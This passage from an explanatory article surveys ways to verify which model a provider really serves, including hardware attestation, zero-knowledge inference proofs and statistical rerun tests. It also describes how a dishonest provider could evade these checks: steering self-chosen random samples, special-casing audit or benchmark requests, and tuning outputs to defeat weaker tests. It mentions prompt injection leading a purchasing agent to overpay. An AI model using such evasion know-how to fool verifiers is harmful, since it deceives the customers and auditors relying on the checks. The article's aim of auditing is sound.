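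Other systems take further measurements while running. Sokolov mentions Keylime, which repeatedly checks a machine's reports against reference values, and a Linux feature that could measure a model file. Such checks can catch unexpected files, but not an attack that changes only a running program's memory.

Prompt injection doesn't need to change any software, because the planted text reaches the model as ordinary input. So the order for overpriced paper would also come with a valid report.

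### Physical access

Attestation also depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret. Since 2025, academic researchers have published physical attacks that extracted attestation keys from some server processors. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran, and the signature will still trace back to the manufacturer's certificate. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to withstand such attacks, so data centre owners have to control who can physically reach the machines. Omega's threat model also excludes physical attacks.

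These attacks matter most when the party under suspicion has the machine in its own building, as a dishonest operator with its own servers or a cost-cutting provider would. A provider that only wants to save money might find an attack worth the trouble, because a single stolen key could support false reports about many requests until the manufacturer or the verifier stopped accepting it. The attacks hardly matter when the firm has made an honest mistake, or when an outsider can reach the server only over the internet.

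If the firm instead rents its server from a cloud company, it has no physical access to the machine, but the shop then has to trust the cloud company. Jin and colleagues state that they trust AWS to measure the enclave correctly and protect the signing keys.

A verifier can reduce the risk by accepting only particular machines. Birkholz and colleagues note that it can store the keys of individual devices located in a secure building, instead of trusting every device a manufacturer has made. It would then reject a key taken from a machine elsewhere.

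Apple planned for physical attacks from the start. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple also hides users' identities from the system that assigns requests to servers, so an attacker who has compromised one server can't send a particular person's requests there. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the hardware for the servers at Google. Software components that could leak users' data must also pass attestation through at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor's chip isn't enough to fake the result.

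## Can a cryptographic proof show which model answered?

Even if the provider's server supported attestation, the shop would still have to trust the chip maker and whoever guards the machine. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) removes the need for that trust. The provider sends a mathematical proof with each answer that anyone can use to check that the answer came from a particular set of weights, without seeing the weights.

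### The exact claim

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement. The provider publishes the model's architecture, A, which fixes the number, size and arrangement of its layers. It keeps the weights, W, secret but publishes a commitment to them, Com(W). For an input x, it returns an output y and a proof π. The verifier then runs:

```
Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π)  →  accept or reject
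```

The verifier should accept only if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes A produce y from x. For the purchasing agent, x would be everything the model reads, including the system prompt and the product pages, and y might be the $480 order. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model that ordered $495 of paper instead, the provider could not produce a valid proof for that order, because the committed weights produce a different one.

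If the cheaper model wrote the same order as the committed model would, the provider could run the committed model afterwards and prove the result. The proof therefore shows that the committed model gives this order, but not that the provider used it the first time. That rarely matters to the shop, and the provider saves nothing by running both models.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of the computation in a language model consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), with weights in one and the data being processed in the other. Checking such a product is much cheaper than computing it. Suppose the provider claims that W times X equals Y:

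```
W = | 2  5 |     X = | 4  1 |     Y = | 38  37 |
    | 3  1 |         | 6  7 |         | 18  10 |
```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (3, 8), and multiplies both sides of the claim by them:

- X times r is (4 × 3 + 1 × 8, 6 × 3 + 7 × 8) = (20, 74).
- W times that result is (2 × 20 + 5 × 74, 3 × 20 + 1 × 74) = (410, 134).
- Y times r is (38 × 3 + 37 × 8, 18 × 3 + 10 × 8) = (410, 134).

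The last two results match, so the verifier accepts. If the provider had written 36 instead of 37, Y times r would have begun with 402 and the check would have failed. The verifier would miss this error only if the second random number were 0, which happens one time in 97 if the verifier picks from 0 to 96. Real systems pick from a far larger range.

The saving is negligible for small matrices. But for two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking it takes about 50 million.

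The provider must commit to Y before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (3, 8), it could change the first row of Y to (30, 40), which also gives 410. In most systems, the provider computes r itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't know r until Y is fixed. This method is called the Fiat–Shamir transform.

The shop can't run this check itself because it doesn't have W. Proof systems use a related method, the sumcheck protocol. Over several rounds of random challenges, it reduces a claim about the whole product to a claim about one random combination of the weights. The provider gives the value of that combination and proves that it matches the committed weights. Zero-knowledge systems add random masks so that these values reveal nothing about the weights.

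### Softmax, normalisation and rounding

Proof systems work with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, as the toy hash function does. Addition and multiplication suit this arithmetic, but a language model's softmax and normalisation steps don't. Softmax uses exponentials and division to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. Normalisation divides by a square root to rescale a layer's values to a standard size.

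Designers usually replace such steps with lookup tables. A table lists every allowed input with its output, and the provider proves that each pair it used appears in it. Rounding also uses a table. To divide 478 by 16 and round down, the provider supplies the answer 29 and the remainder 14, and the verifier confirms that 16 × 29 + 14 = 478. The provider must also prove that the remainder appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15. Otherwise it could claim an answer of 28 with a remainder of 30.

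*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 700 billion lookups for a single text of 16,384 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (weights).

Working with remainders also creates a loophole. If the prime is 97, then 38 and 135 count as the same number, so a provider could write 135 in place of 38 and pass every check. Some designers choose a prime far larger than any value in the model. Solberg uses a smaller prime, which makes the arithmetic faster, and proves for every step that the true values stay below it.

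### Proving times since 2024

Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) gives proving times for several earlier systems. In 2024, ZKML took about an hour to prove one run of GPT-2, a very small language model, and zkLLM took 803 seconds for Llama-2-13B. Gong and colleagues put the zkLLM proof at about 200 kB. For the smaller Llama-2-7B, Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* cites 388 seconds to generate a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it.

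Two systems from 2026 are much faster. Sable is Solberg's own, and FlashProve comes from Anthropic.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 128 virtual CPU cores | 3,652 s |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 graphics chip | 803 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens |

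The table exaggerates the progress somewhat, because the newer systems ran on newer chips. Llama 4 Maverick is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. According to Solberg, that part has about 16 billion parameters.

Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Solberg estimates that it costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If the purchasing agent made 20 model calls of that length for one order, the proofs would cost $1.28 and take about half an hour on one chip. A shop might accept that for a $480 order, but probably not for a question about opening hours.

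Sable isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the computation. Solberg calculates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and therefore recommends the system for open-weight models. Sable's proofs are large, at about 141 MB for 4,096 tokens.

### Checking a random part of the computation

A provider can save much time by proving only a sample of the work. The Arbitrum Foundation describes one such protocol from Offchain Labs, which develops the Arbitrum blockchain software. The server publishes a commitment to the model's weights once, and a new commitment to the model's internal values for each query. The client then picks a random spot near the output and follows one path back through the layers, asking the server to reveal the values along it.

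This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker. It assumes that models which behave differently also have clearly different internal values. The researchers found this to be true of Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, and they detected the faked values they tried. These experiments cover only particular models and attacks, and do not prove mathematically that no cheat will work.

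One check may also miss a cheat that many checks would catch. If each check had only a 10% chance of detecting a substituted model, a provider that cheated on every query would have about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 checks. An auditor who can send many queries would probably catch it, but the shop has only one order to check and would learn much less.

Song describes another scheme, by Lim and Yong, that generates full proofs for a few randomly chosen blocks of the model. For Llama-2-70B, it proved 5 of 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds. The scheme needs random numbers from an outside source. If the provider instead derives the random choice by hashing its own commitments, it can keep making small changes until the choice misses the blocks it altered. Song notes that this search takes only 12.5 milliseconds.

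### How FlashProve works

Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, as open-source software on 2 November 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says the company had publicly committed to building such a prototype. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

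The researchers tested it on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had released. Using it involves four steps:

1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and publishes a commitment to its weights, a file of 6.5 MB. This takes about 39 minutes.
2. The model answers a request.
3. The prover recomputes the request in whole numbers, loading the weights one layer at a time, and generates a proof of about 18.8 MB.
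4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply. This takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needs no graphics chip.

Solberg reports that one FlashProve commitment covers 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, after which the provider must make a new one. Song explains that such a limit arises because each proof opens a few positions in an encoded copy of the weights, and random padding hides the weights only while the total number of opened positions stays small.

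An H100 generates proofs for about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests. A full batch takes almost four minutes, so the shop would usually receive the order well before the proof.

Anthropic measured the overhead of proving at roughly 70 to 95 times the graphics chip time of vLLM, a common program for running models. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* compares this with serving the model, but Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* specifies that the baseline is prompt processing. Writing a reply takes more chip time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead relative to a complete request would be lower, though still far too high for a provider to prove every reply. Proving one request in a hundred, chosen at random after the replies were sent, would add roughly 70% to 95% to the chip time spent processing prompts.

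Earlier attempts at this scale were much slower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. Anthropic also mentions Attestable, a company that claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code.

By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the one that follows the text in the window. A second setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser rule. Ticong reports that the researchers measured no difference in speed, probably because the prover must process the whole window either way. The shop should insist on the second setting, since a proof of one token could leave the amount and the delivery address unchecked. Solberg points out that even then, FlashProve would accept a reply that somebody had cut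 short, because it would look like a valid shorter reply.

The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify three properties of the protocol. An honest provider can always produce a valid proof (completeness), a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of proving a false claim (soundness), and the proof reveals nothing about the weights (zero knowledge). These results don't automatically extend to the fast C++ verifier that customers would use. That verifier agreed with a slower one written in Lean on every test proof, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

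FlashProve is not ready for the purchasing agent. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, which a system prompt, a tool list and one product page could easily exceed. It supports only mixture-of-experts models and, according to its repository, is an unmaintained research artifact. Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its Claude services.

### Integer proofs and floating-point answers

Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after most steps. Because of this rounding, the result can vary slightly with the order in which a chip adds the numbers, so the same model and prompt may give different answers on different machines. Proof systems need a calculation with exactly one right answer. FlashProve therefore proves statements about a whole-number copy of the model, which sometimes picks a different next token than the original.

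Solberg reports that in Anthropic's tests, the copy's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If disagreements occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 tries. The researchers also scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference. None matched the copy's first choice at every position, so an honest provider would fail the strict check on all of them.

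The provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number copy to its customers, who then get a slightly different model from the original. Solberg tested how much accuracy Sable's copy loses. On Qwen2.5-32B, the copy's top-ranked token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, the copies scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test, so most of the changed tokens seem to be harmless alternatives. FlashProve's team did not run such tests on its own copy.

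Alternatively, the provider can keep serving the floating-point model and use the looser rule. Suppose the copy gives "paper" a score of 8.1 and "card" 8.0, while the floating-point model puts "card" just ahead. The strict rule rejects "card", but a rule that allows a gap of 0.5 accepts it. The looser rule would also accept "card" from a cheaper model that happened to choose the same word, so, as Ticong notes, it does not establish how the provider generated the text. Passing shows only that the committed model could plausibly have written the reply, and how strong that evidence is depends on the limits the verifier sets.

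### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Liang Song, tries to remove the mismatch by checking the floating-point computation itself.

The provider commits to its real weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for picking tokens. It then serves the model as usual while the software records intermediate results. After the reply, the prover commits to this record and proves a random sample of steps. For each sampled step, it computes a reference result from the inputs the server used and shows that the server's output is within the permitted rounding error. Because each check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

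Song found no false rejections when applying this test to about 1.85 million honest matrix computations from five models. In a separate test on Qwen3-0.6B with fewer samples, the verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, which included 4-bit weights, skipped layers and an altered system prompt.

The price is a tolerance for partial cheating. At the default threshold of 0.5, the system guarantees to catch a provider only if at least half of the computation in one of its categories, or half of the generated tokens, is wrong. A lower threshold takes more samples:

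| Share of bad work allowed | Samples | Relative proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| Under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| Under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The 315 samples consist of 105 from each of three pools. If half of a pool is bad, the chance that all 105 samples miss the bad half is 1 in 2^105. Song assumes that a provider might retry up to 2^64 times, which would still give it only about a one in two trillion chance of avoiding detection.

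These thresholds make sense for a provider that cuts costs by replacing the whole model, since that makes every step wrong. They suit the shop less well, because changing the amount in an order may take a single token, and Song excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. Song also excludes cheats designed to get around the checks, one of which might avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt.

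Even with sampling, the proofs still take a lot of computation. For Qwen3-0.6B, which is hundreds of times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, generating a proof took about 570 seconds in total, 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song proposes proving at most 1% of replies, which would roughly double the provider's computing costs. A demonstration on a 30-billion-parameter model covered only some components, revealed the weights it used and did not connect the proof to the reply. The proof that the newest version is zero-knowledge is also incomplete.

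### What a valid proof leaves open

All these proofs refer to a commitment, not to a model's name. A provider could commit to a cheaper model's weights, advertise the model as a more expensive one and attach a valid proof to every reply. Ticong therefore advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity, rather than from the service they are checking.

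If the weights are open, customers may be able to confirm for themselves that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. Anyone can download the published model, convert it with Sable's software and recompute the commitment. If the weights are secret, someone with access has to confirm the match. That could be an evaluator who received proofs under the same commitment while testing the model.

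Gong and colleagues found that when a system publishes the architecture but keeps the weights secret, a valid proof doesn't show that the provider did as much computation as the model's declared size implies. They call for further protections that tie the proof to the work done. Their attack doesn't cover systems that bind the commitment to public weights or a reference model, so a trusted commitment helps here too. They add that behavioural tests, comparisons with a reference model and usage data may expose a provider that greatly overstates its model's size. Song disregards the declared size and relies on an official commitment published with the model's test results.

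The prompt needs its own check. FlashProve's verifier uses the request as an input, so an auditor who knows the firm's system prompt can confirm that the request contains it. The shop can't do this if the firm keeps the prompt private. If the provider secretly added text, as someone may have done in Parikh's Grok test, the proof would fail unless the provider disclosed that text. FlashProve-Next includes hidden prompts in the commitment, so a proof can show that the model received the committed prompt without revealing it. Someone still has to confirm that the committed prompt is the one the firm published.

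An old proof also remains valid, so the shop should require the agent to include a fresh nonce in the request that the proof covers.

Each proof covers a single model call. The firm's software decides what goes into that call and what happens to the reply, so it could obtain a valid proof for a $480 order and then send the shop an order for $490. The shop can catch this by comparing the order with the proven reply. But the proof doesn't show whether the guardrail ran, whether the search tool returned real prices, or whether the firm asked the model ten times and kept the answer it liked.

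## Can the answers themselves reveal a substituted model?

Attestation and cryptographic proofs require the provider's cooperation. Without it, the firm that runs the purchasing agent has only the model's answers to examine. The firm can examine them better than the shop can, because it knows most of the text the model received, while the shop sees only the finished order.

How much the answers can reveal depends on what the firm has to compare them with. If the developer has released the weights, the firm or its auditor can download the model and rerun a request on its own copy. Sometimes an exact rerun is impossible, for example because the provider won't disclose the random numbers it used to pick words. The firm can then collect answers from the provider and from a trusted copy, and test whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain.

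### Why identical requests get different answers

Rerunning prompts on a known copy of a model does not settle whether a service runs the same model, even though the same weights and prompt should give the same answer. Cai, Shi and colleagues tried this comparison with two open models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). They sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies, using settings that always pick the highest-scoring token, and the answers never matched exactly.

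The reason is the rounding in floating-point arithmetic, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, and the score for the word "paper" is the sum of 100, −100 and 0.4:

```
(100 + −100) + 0.4  =  0 + 0.4     =  0.4
(100 + 0.4) + −100  =  100 + −100  =  0      (100.4 rounds to 100)
```

If the word "card" scores 0.2, the model writes "paper" after the first calculation and "card" after the second. Real chips keep more digits and add thousands of terms, so the differences are usually tiny and change the word only when two candidates are almost tied.

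The order of the additions depends on what else the server is doing. To save time, a server processes requests from many customers together in a batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that graphics chips split long sums into parts and then add up the parts, and that the number of parts can depend on the size of the batch. So the purchasing agent might get a different answer because another customer's request arrived at the same moment. Different chips and serving software also add in different orders.

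Batching directly changes few tokens, between 0.3% and 1.3% in the five open models that Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured in *MarginGate*. But each token depends on the ones before it, so one change can alter the rest of the answer. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and then again in batches. The two answers to a request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but almost nothing matched after the first difference.

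### Token-DiFR

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rerun test, Token-DiFR, that tolerates this rounding. It relies on the way many servers pick tokens. The model gives every candidate token a score. The server then adds a random number, scaled by a setting called the temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them, so an honest provider has almost no freedom in which tokens it outputs.

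The test has five steps:

1. The firm and the provider agree on the weights, precision, sampling settings and seed.
2. The provider answers the request as usual.
3. The firm feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into its own copy of the model, which calculates the scores at every position.
4. The firm recreates the random numbers from the seed, finds the token its copy would have picked at each position, and measures how far the provider's token falls short of it.
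5. The firm averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs.

Suppose the firm's copy produces these values for one word of the order, at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Score | Random number | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| card | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0 |
| paper | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| ink | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

The firm's copy picks "card". If the provider's answer also has "card", the gap is zero. A gap of 0.2 for "paper" could easily be a rounding difference, but a gap of 2.4 for "ink" is hard to explain that way. The method caps very large gaps so that a few outlier tokens don't dominate the average.

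In the third step, the firm's copy evaluates each token of the provider's answer given the provider's earlier tokens, instead of writing its own answer. This prevents one early difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison. It also saves money, because a model can process existing text in parallel, often three to five times as fast as it can write new text.

### How much text Token-DiFR needs

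In most of the honest set-ups that Karvonen and colleagues tested, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Models with 4-bit weights still matched on 92% or 93%. A single sentence therefore gives little evidence about precision, and a verifier has to combine evidence from many tokens.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered model scores worse than an honest batch, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, Token-DiFR reached an AUC of 0.9993 for 4-bit weights with 300 tokens. That average covers all thresholds, including ones that would accuse many honest providers. Counting only thresholds that keep false alarms under 1%, the AUC was 0.9768. If it is scaled in the usual way, this corresponds to catching about 95% of the altered batches.

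The table gives the stricter measure for several changes to the same model:

| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage for the model's working memory of the text | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The method misses the small temperature change entirely here because the honest runs came from several kinds of chip, which made them vary a good deal. When the firm's chips and software matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

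At a 1% false-alarm rate, an auditor who tested an honest provider every day would wrongly flag it three or four times a year. The auditor should therefore repeat the test before accusing a flagged provider.

The threshold also depends on what the auditor accepts as honest. One legitimate program for running Qwen3-30B-A3B produced gaps about as large as those from 8-bit storage. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline because including it would have hidden the change they wanted to detect. They argue that users must decide which differences between programs are acceptable.

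Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the provider, but the provider has to let customers set the seed and disclose how it picks tokens. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the main model to check.

If the provider won't share a seed, the firm can measure the average probability that its own copy of the model assigns to the provider's tokens. This method needs about five to ten times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect some changes, such as lower precision. It is also easier to defeat, because many different texts have the same average, and a dishonest provider could adjust its settings to bring the average back to normal. In the researchers' tests, such an adjustment made this method almost no better than guessing, while Token-DiFR remained effective.

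A more cooperative provider could send short numerical fingerprints of the model's internal values along with each answer. With this version, called Activation-DiFR, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. A provider can't fake the fingerprints without also running the claimed model, but they show only that the model processed the text, not that it chose the words, so a provider could write the order by some other means and then fingerprint it correctly.

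### Five live services

At a temperature of zero, the model picks tokens without random numbers, so the firm doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. They sent each company 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens of answers, and compared the gaps with those from their own copies at several precisions.

Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit model, consistent with how Groq described its service. Silicon Flow advertised an 8-bit version, and its answers looked like those of an 8-bit model. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more.

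The researchers describe a high score as evidence of a different specification, not of worse quality, so these three were not necessarily serving an inferior model. When they inspected the answers from Cerebras and DeepInfra, they found that both services used an older conversation format with an older system prompt. This probably explains much of the divergence, though the researchers did not separate it from other causes. A different specification would still be a useful discovery for the firm, since its manifest would be wrong about what the model receives.

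Testing at temperature zero is good for finding honest mistakes, but few customers use that setting for everyday work. A provider that treated temperature-zero requests differently from ordinary traffic would pass the test. Checking the agent's real requests requires the seed.

### Servers that always give the same answer

If the provider's server always produced the same result for the same request, the firm could check for exact equality instead of using averages and thresholds. Suppose an order is 50 tokens long and each token from an honest but nondeterministic server has a 98% chance of matching the firm's copy. All 50 would match only about 36% of the time, so an equality check would reject most honest orders. With a deterministic server and an identical copy, every honest order would match, while a 4-bit model that matched on 93% of tokens would produce a fully matching order only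 about 3% of the time.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a deterministic inference system as one in which two requests with the same prompt and random starting state always get identical scores, down to the last bit, at every position that both reach. The model, hardware and software must stay the same, but the batch and the rest of the server's workload may vary.

The popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang already offer modes meant to achieve this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode cut the tokens processed per second by 24% to 36% on large jobs. The mode also slows down customers who don't need it. With 11 requests in progress, turning it on for one cut the output from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

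These modes don't always work either. Qin and colleagues compared the scores for identical requests under different batch sizes, ways of splitting a long prompt, and uses of stored results. vLLM's mode passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but every version of both programs' modes failed some comparisons on Gemma 3 4B. When they split the same prompt into pieces of different sizes, for example, the scores from vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons.

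Three newer systems try to make determinism cheaper or more reliable.

**LLM-42**, from Gond and colleagues, generates tokens at full speed and then checks them. It recomputes recent tokens in groups of a fixed size, so that the chip always adds numbers in the same order. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the corrected version. It runs this check only for customers who ask for determinism. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary speed. Even when every request was deterministic, it rewrote at most 11% of tokens. The researchers tested it only on Llama 3.1 8B.

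**MarginGate** checks fewer tokens. Chu and colleagues noticed that changes usually happen when the two highest scores are close, so MarginGate recomputes a token only when the gap between them is below a set limit. On Llama 3.1 8B, it checked 19% of steps and still produced identical answers in every test. The limit has to suit the model. On a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason, near-ties were so common that MarginGate checked half of all steps and took longer than LLM-42. MarginGate works only when the server always picks the highest-scoring token.

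Qin and colleagues wrote **Vosti**, a new serving program with a machine-checked proof that neither its scheduling nor its calculations can make one customer's scores depend on another's requests. The proof assumes that some components work correctly, including the compiler that turns the code into instructions for the chip. Vosti also passed all 5,488 of the researchers' comparisons on seven models.

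| System | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| LLM-42, checking every request | 48–72% more time than ordinary serving, as measured by Chu and colleagues |
| MarginGate | 9–85% more time, depending on the model |
| Vosti | Writes 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but slower than SGLang's |

These figures come from different chips and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They do suggest that determinism adds much less overhead than a cryptographic proof of every answer.

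A server can repeat the wrong model's answer perfectly, so determinism alone isn't evidence of honesty. Qin and colleagues point out that their definition doesn't require the scores to be correct. The firm still has to rerun requests, and to check for exact equality it needs the provider's software and the same kind of chip. Few auditors could keep a matching machine for every provider, so most would probably still need a tolerant test such as Token-DiFR.

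### Testing two sets of answers

When the firm can't reproduce the provider's random numbers, it can compare many answers from the service with many from the trusted copy. The null hypothesis is that the service gives each possible answer with the same probability as the trusted copy does. The firm measures the difference between the two sets of answers and calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be if the null hypothesis were true. If that probability is below 5%, the firm rejects the hypothesis. An honest provider should therefore fail about one test in 20. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real substitution.

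One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Cai and colleagues took it from earlier work by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. It starts with a measure of similarity, k, such as the number of positions at which two texts have the same token. The test then asks whether texts from the same source resemble each other more than texts from different sources do:

```
MMD² = average k within the service's answers
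     + average k within the trusted copy's answers
     − 2 × average k between the two sets
```

Suppose the trusted copy writes "buy white paper" and "buy plain paper", while the service writes "buy white card" and "order white card". The trusted copy's two answers share two words, and so do the service's. The four pairs that combine one answer from each source share 2, 1, 1 and 0 words, an average of 1. So MMD² is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

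To judge whether 2 is large, the firm shuffles the four texts into new pairs and repeats the calculation. There are only two other ways to pair them, and both give −1. The real grouping has the highest value of the three, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four texts are too few to show that the sources differ. With 100 answers from each source, there are far more possible groupings, and a real difference can produce a value that would rarely occur by chance.

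### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a test that needs only one answer from the service per prompt. The auditor gets 100 answers to that prompt from the trusted copy and checks where the service's answer falls among them.

The test orders the answers by score. For each token in an answer, the trusted copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the test records the rank of the one used. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of these ranks. An answer whose three tokens ranked 1, 1 and 4 would score (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3, or 0.46. A higher score generally means that the wording is less probable under the trusted copy.

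If the service's answer scores higher than 62 of the trusted copy's 100 answers, its rank is 0.62. When both run the same model, the rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the ranks from many prompts should spread out evenly. The auditor sorts them and measures their distance from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

```
ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²
```

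Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest rank. For four prompts, evenly spread ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give a statistic of 0.02. If the service's answers were consistently more surprising, with ranks of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the statistic would be 0.51.

This test suits an agent better than MMD does. The firm can use the agent's ordinary requests and send each one once, so the provider has no obvious sign of an audit. The MMD test in the same study sent each prompt ten times. But the rank test needs the trusted copy's probabilities as well as its answers, so the auditor must run the model.

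Zhu and colleagues gave both tests 100 queries to the service, with answers of up to 30 tokens. They varied the share of requests that went to the altered model from none to all, and averaged the power over that range:

| Altered model | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| The same three models, 8-bit | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

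Neither test was much use against 8-bit versions. Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects this kind of change within a few thousand tokens, roughly the amount of text in Zhu and colleagues' 100 short answers. Most of the advantage comes from knowing the seed, because rerunning the same model with the same seed can change the output only through rounding, whereas samples drawn with different seeds also differ by chance.

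### Sample tests on live services

Zhu and colleagues also ran their tests 500 times each on commercial services. The rank test rejected the Llama model served by Nebius in 96% of trials and the one served by Novita in 99%, and MMD gave similar results. For Gemma on Nebius, the two tests' rejection rates were 31% and 43%, which the researchers did not count as a significant difference. The tests don't show what was different about the Llama services, which could have been the precision, the prompt format or the model itself.

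MMD rejected Mistral on Hugging Face's service in every trial, but the rank test rejected it in only 19%. The service had been leaving out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and made matching texts look different. After the researchers restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%. An auditor using only MMD might have mistaken the missing space for evidence of a substituted model.

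Different hardware can also raise the false-alarm rate. When the researchers ran the same models on another kind of chip, MMD rejected them in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6% to 9%, compared with the intended 5%. An auditor should therefore set the threshold using honest runs on several machines, as Karvonen and colleagues did, instead of relying on the theoretical rate.

### Close variants and occasional substitution

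Cai and colleagues examined how well the common tests work when a provider replaces the model with a close variant, or replaces it only some of the time.

A classifier trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling models from their own 8-bit versions, with accuracies from about 49% to 52%. In earlier work, the same method had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. Asking the model to identify itself also failed, because the answers gave the model family but not the precision.

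Benchmark scores barely changed. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame a low score on that setting. A provider can also recognise questions from public benchmarks and handle them with special care.

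MMD rarely detected the 8-bit version of the smaller models, even when every answer came from it. Its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate at which it would flag an honest provider. Its power was higher for 70-billion-parameter models, but fell to about 0.05 when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version.

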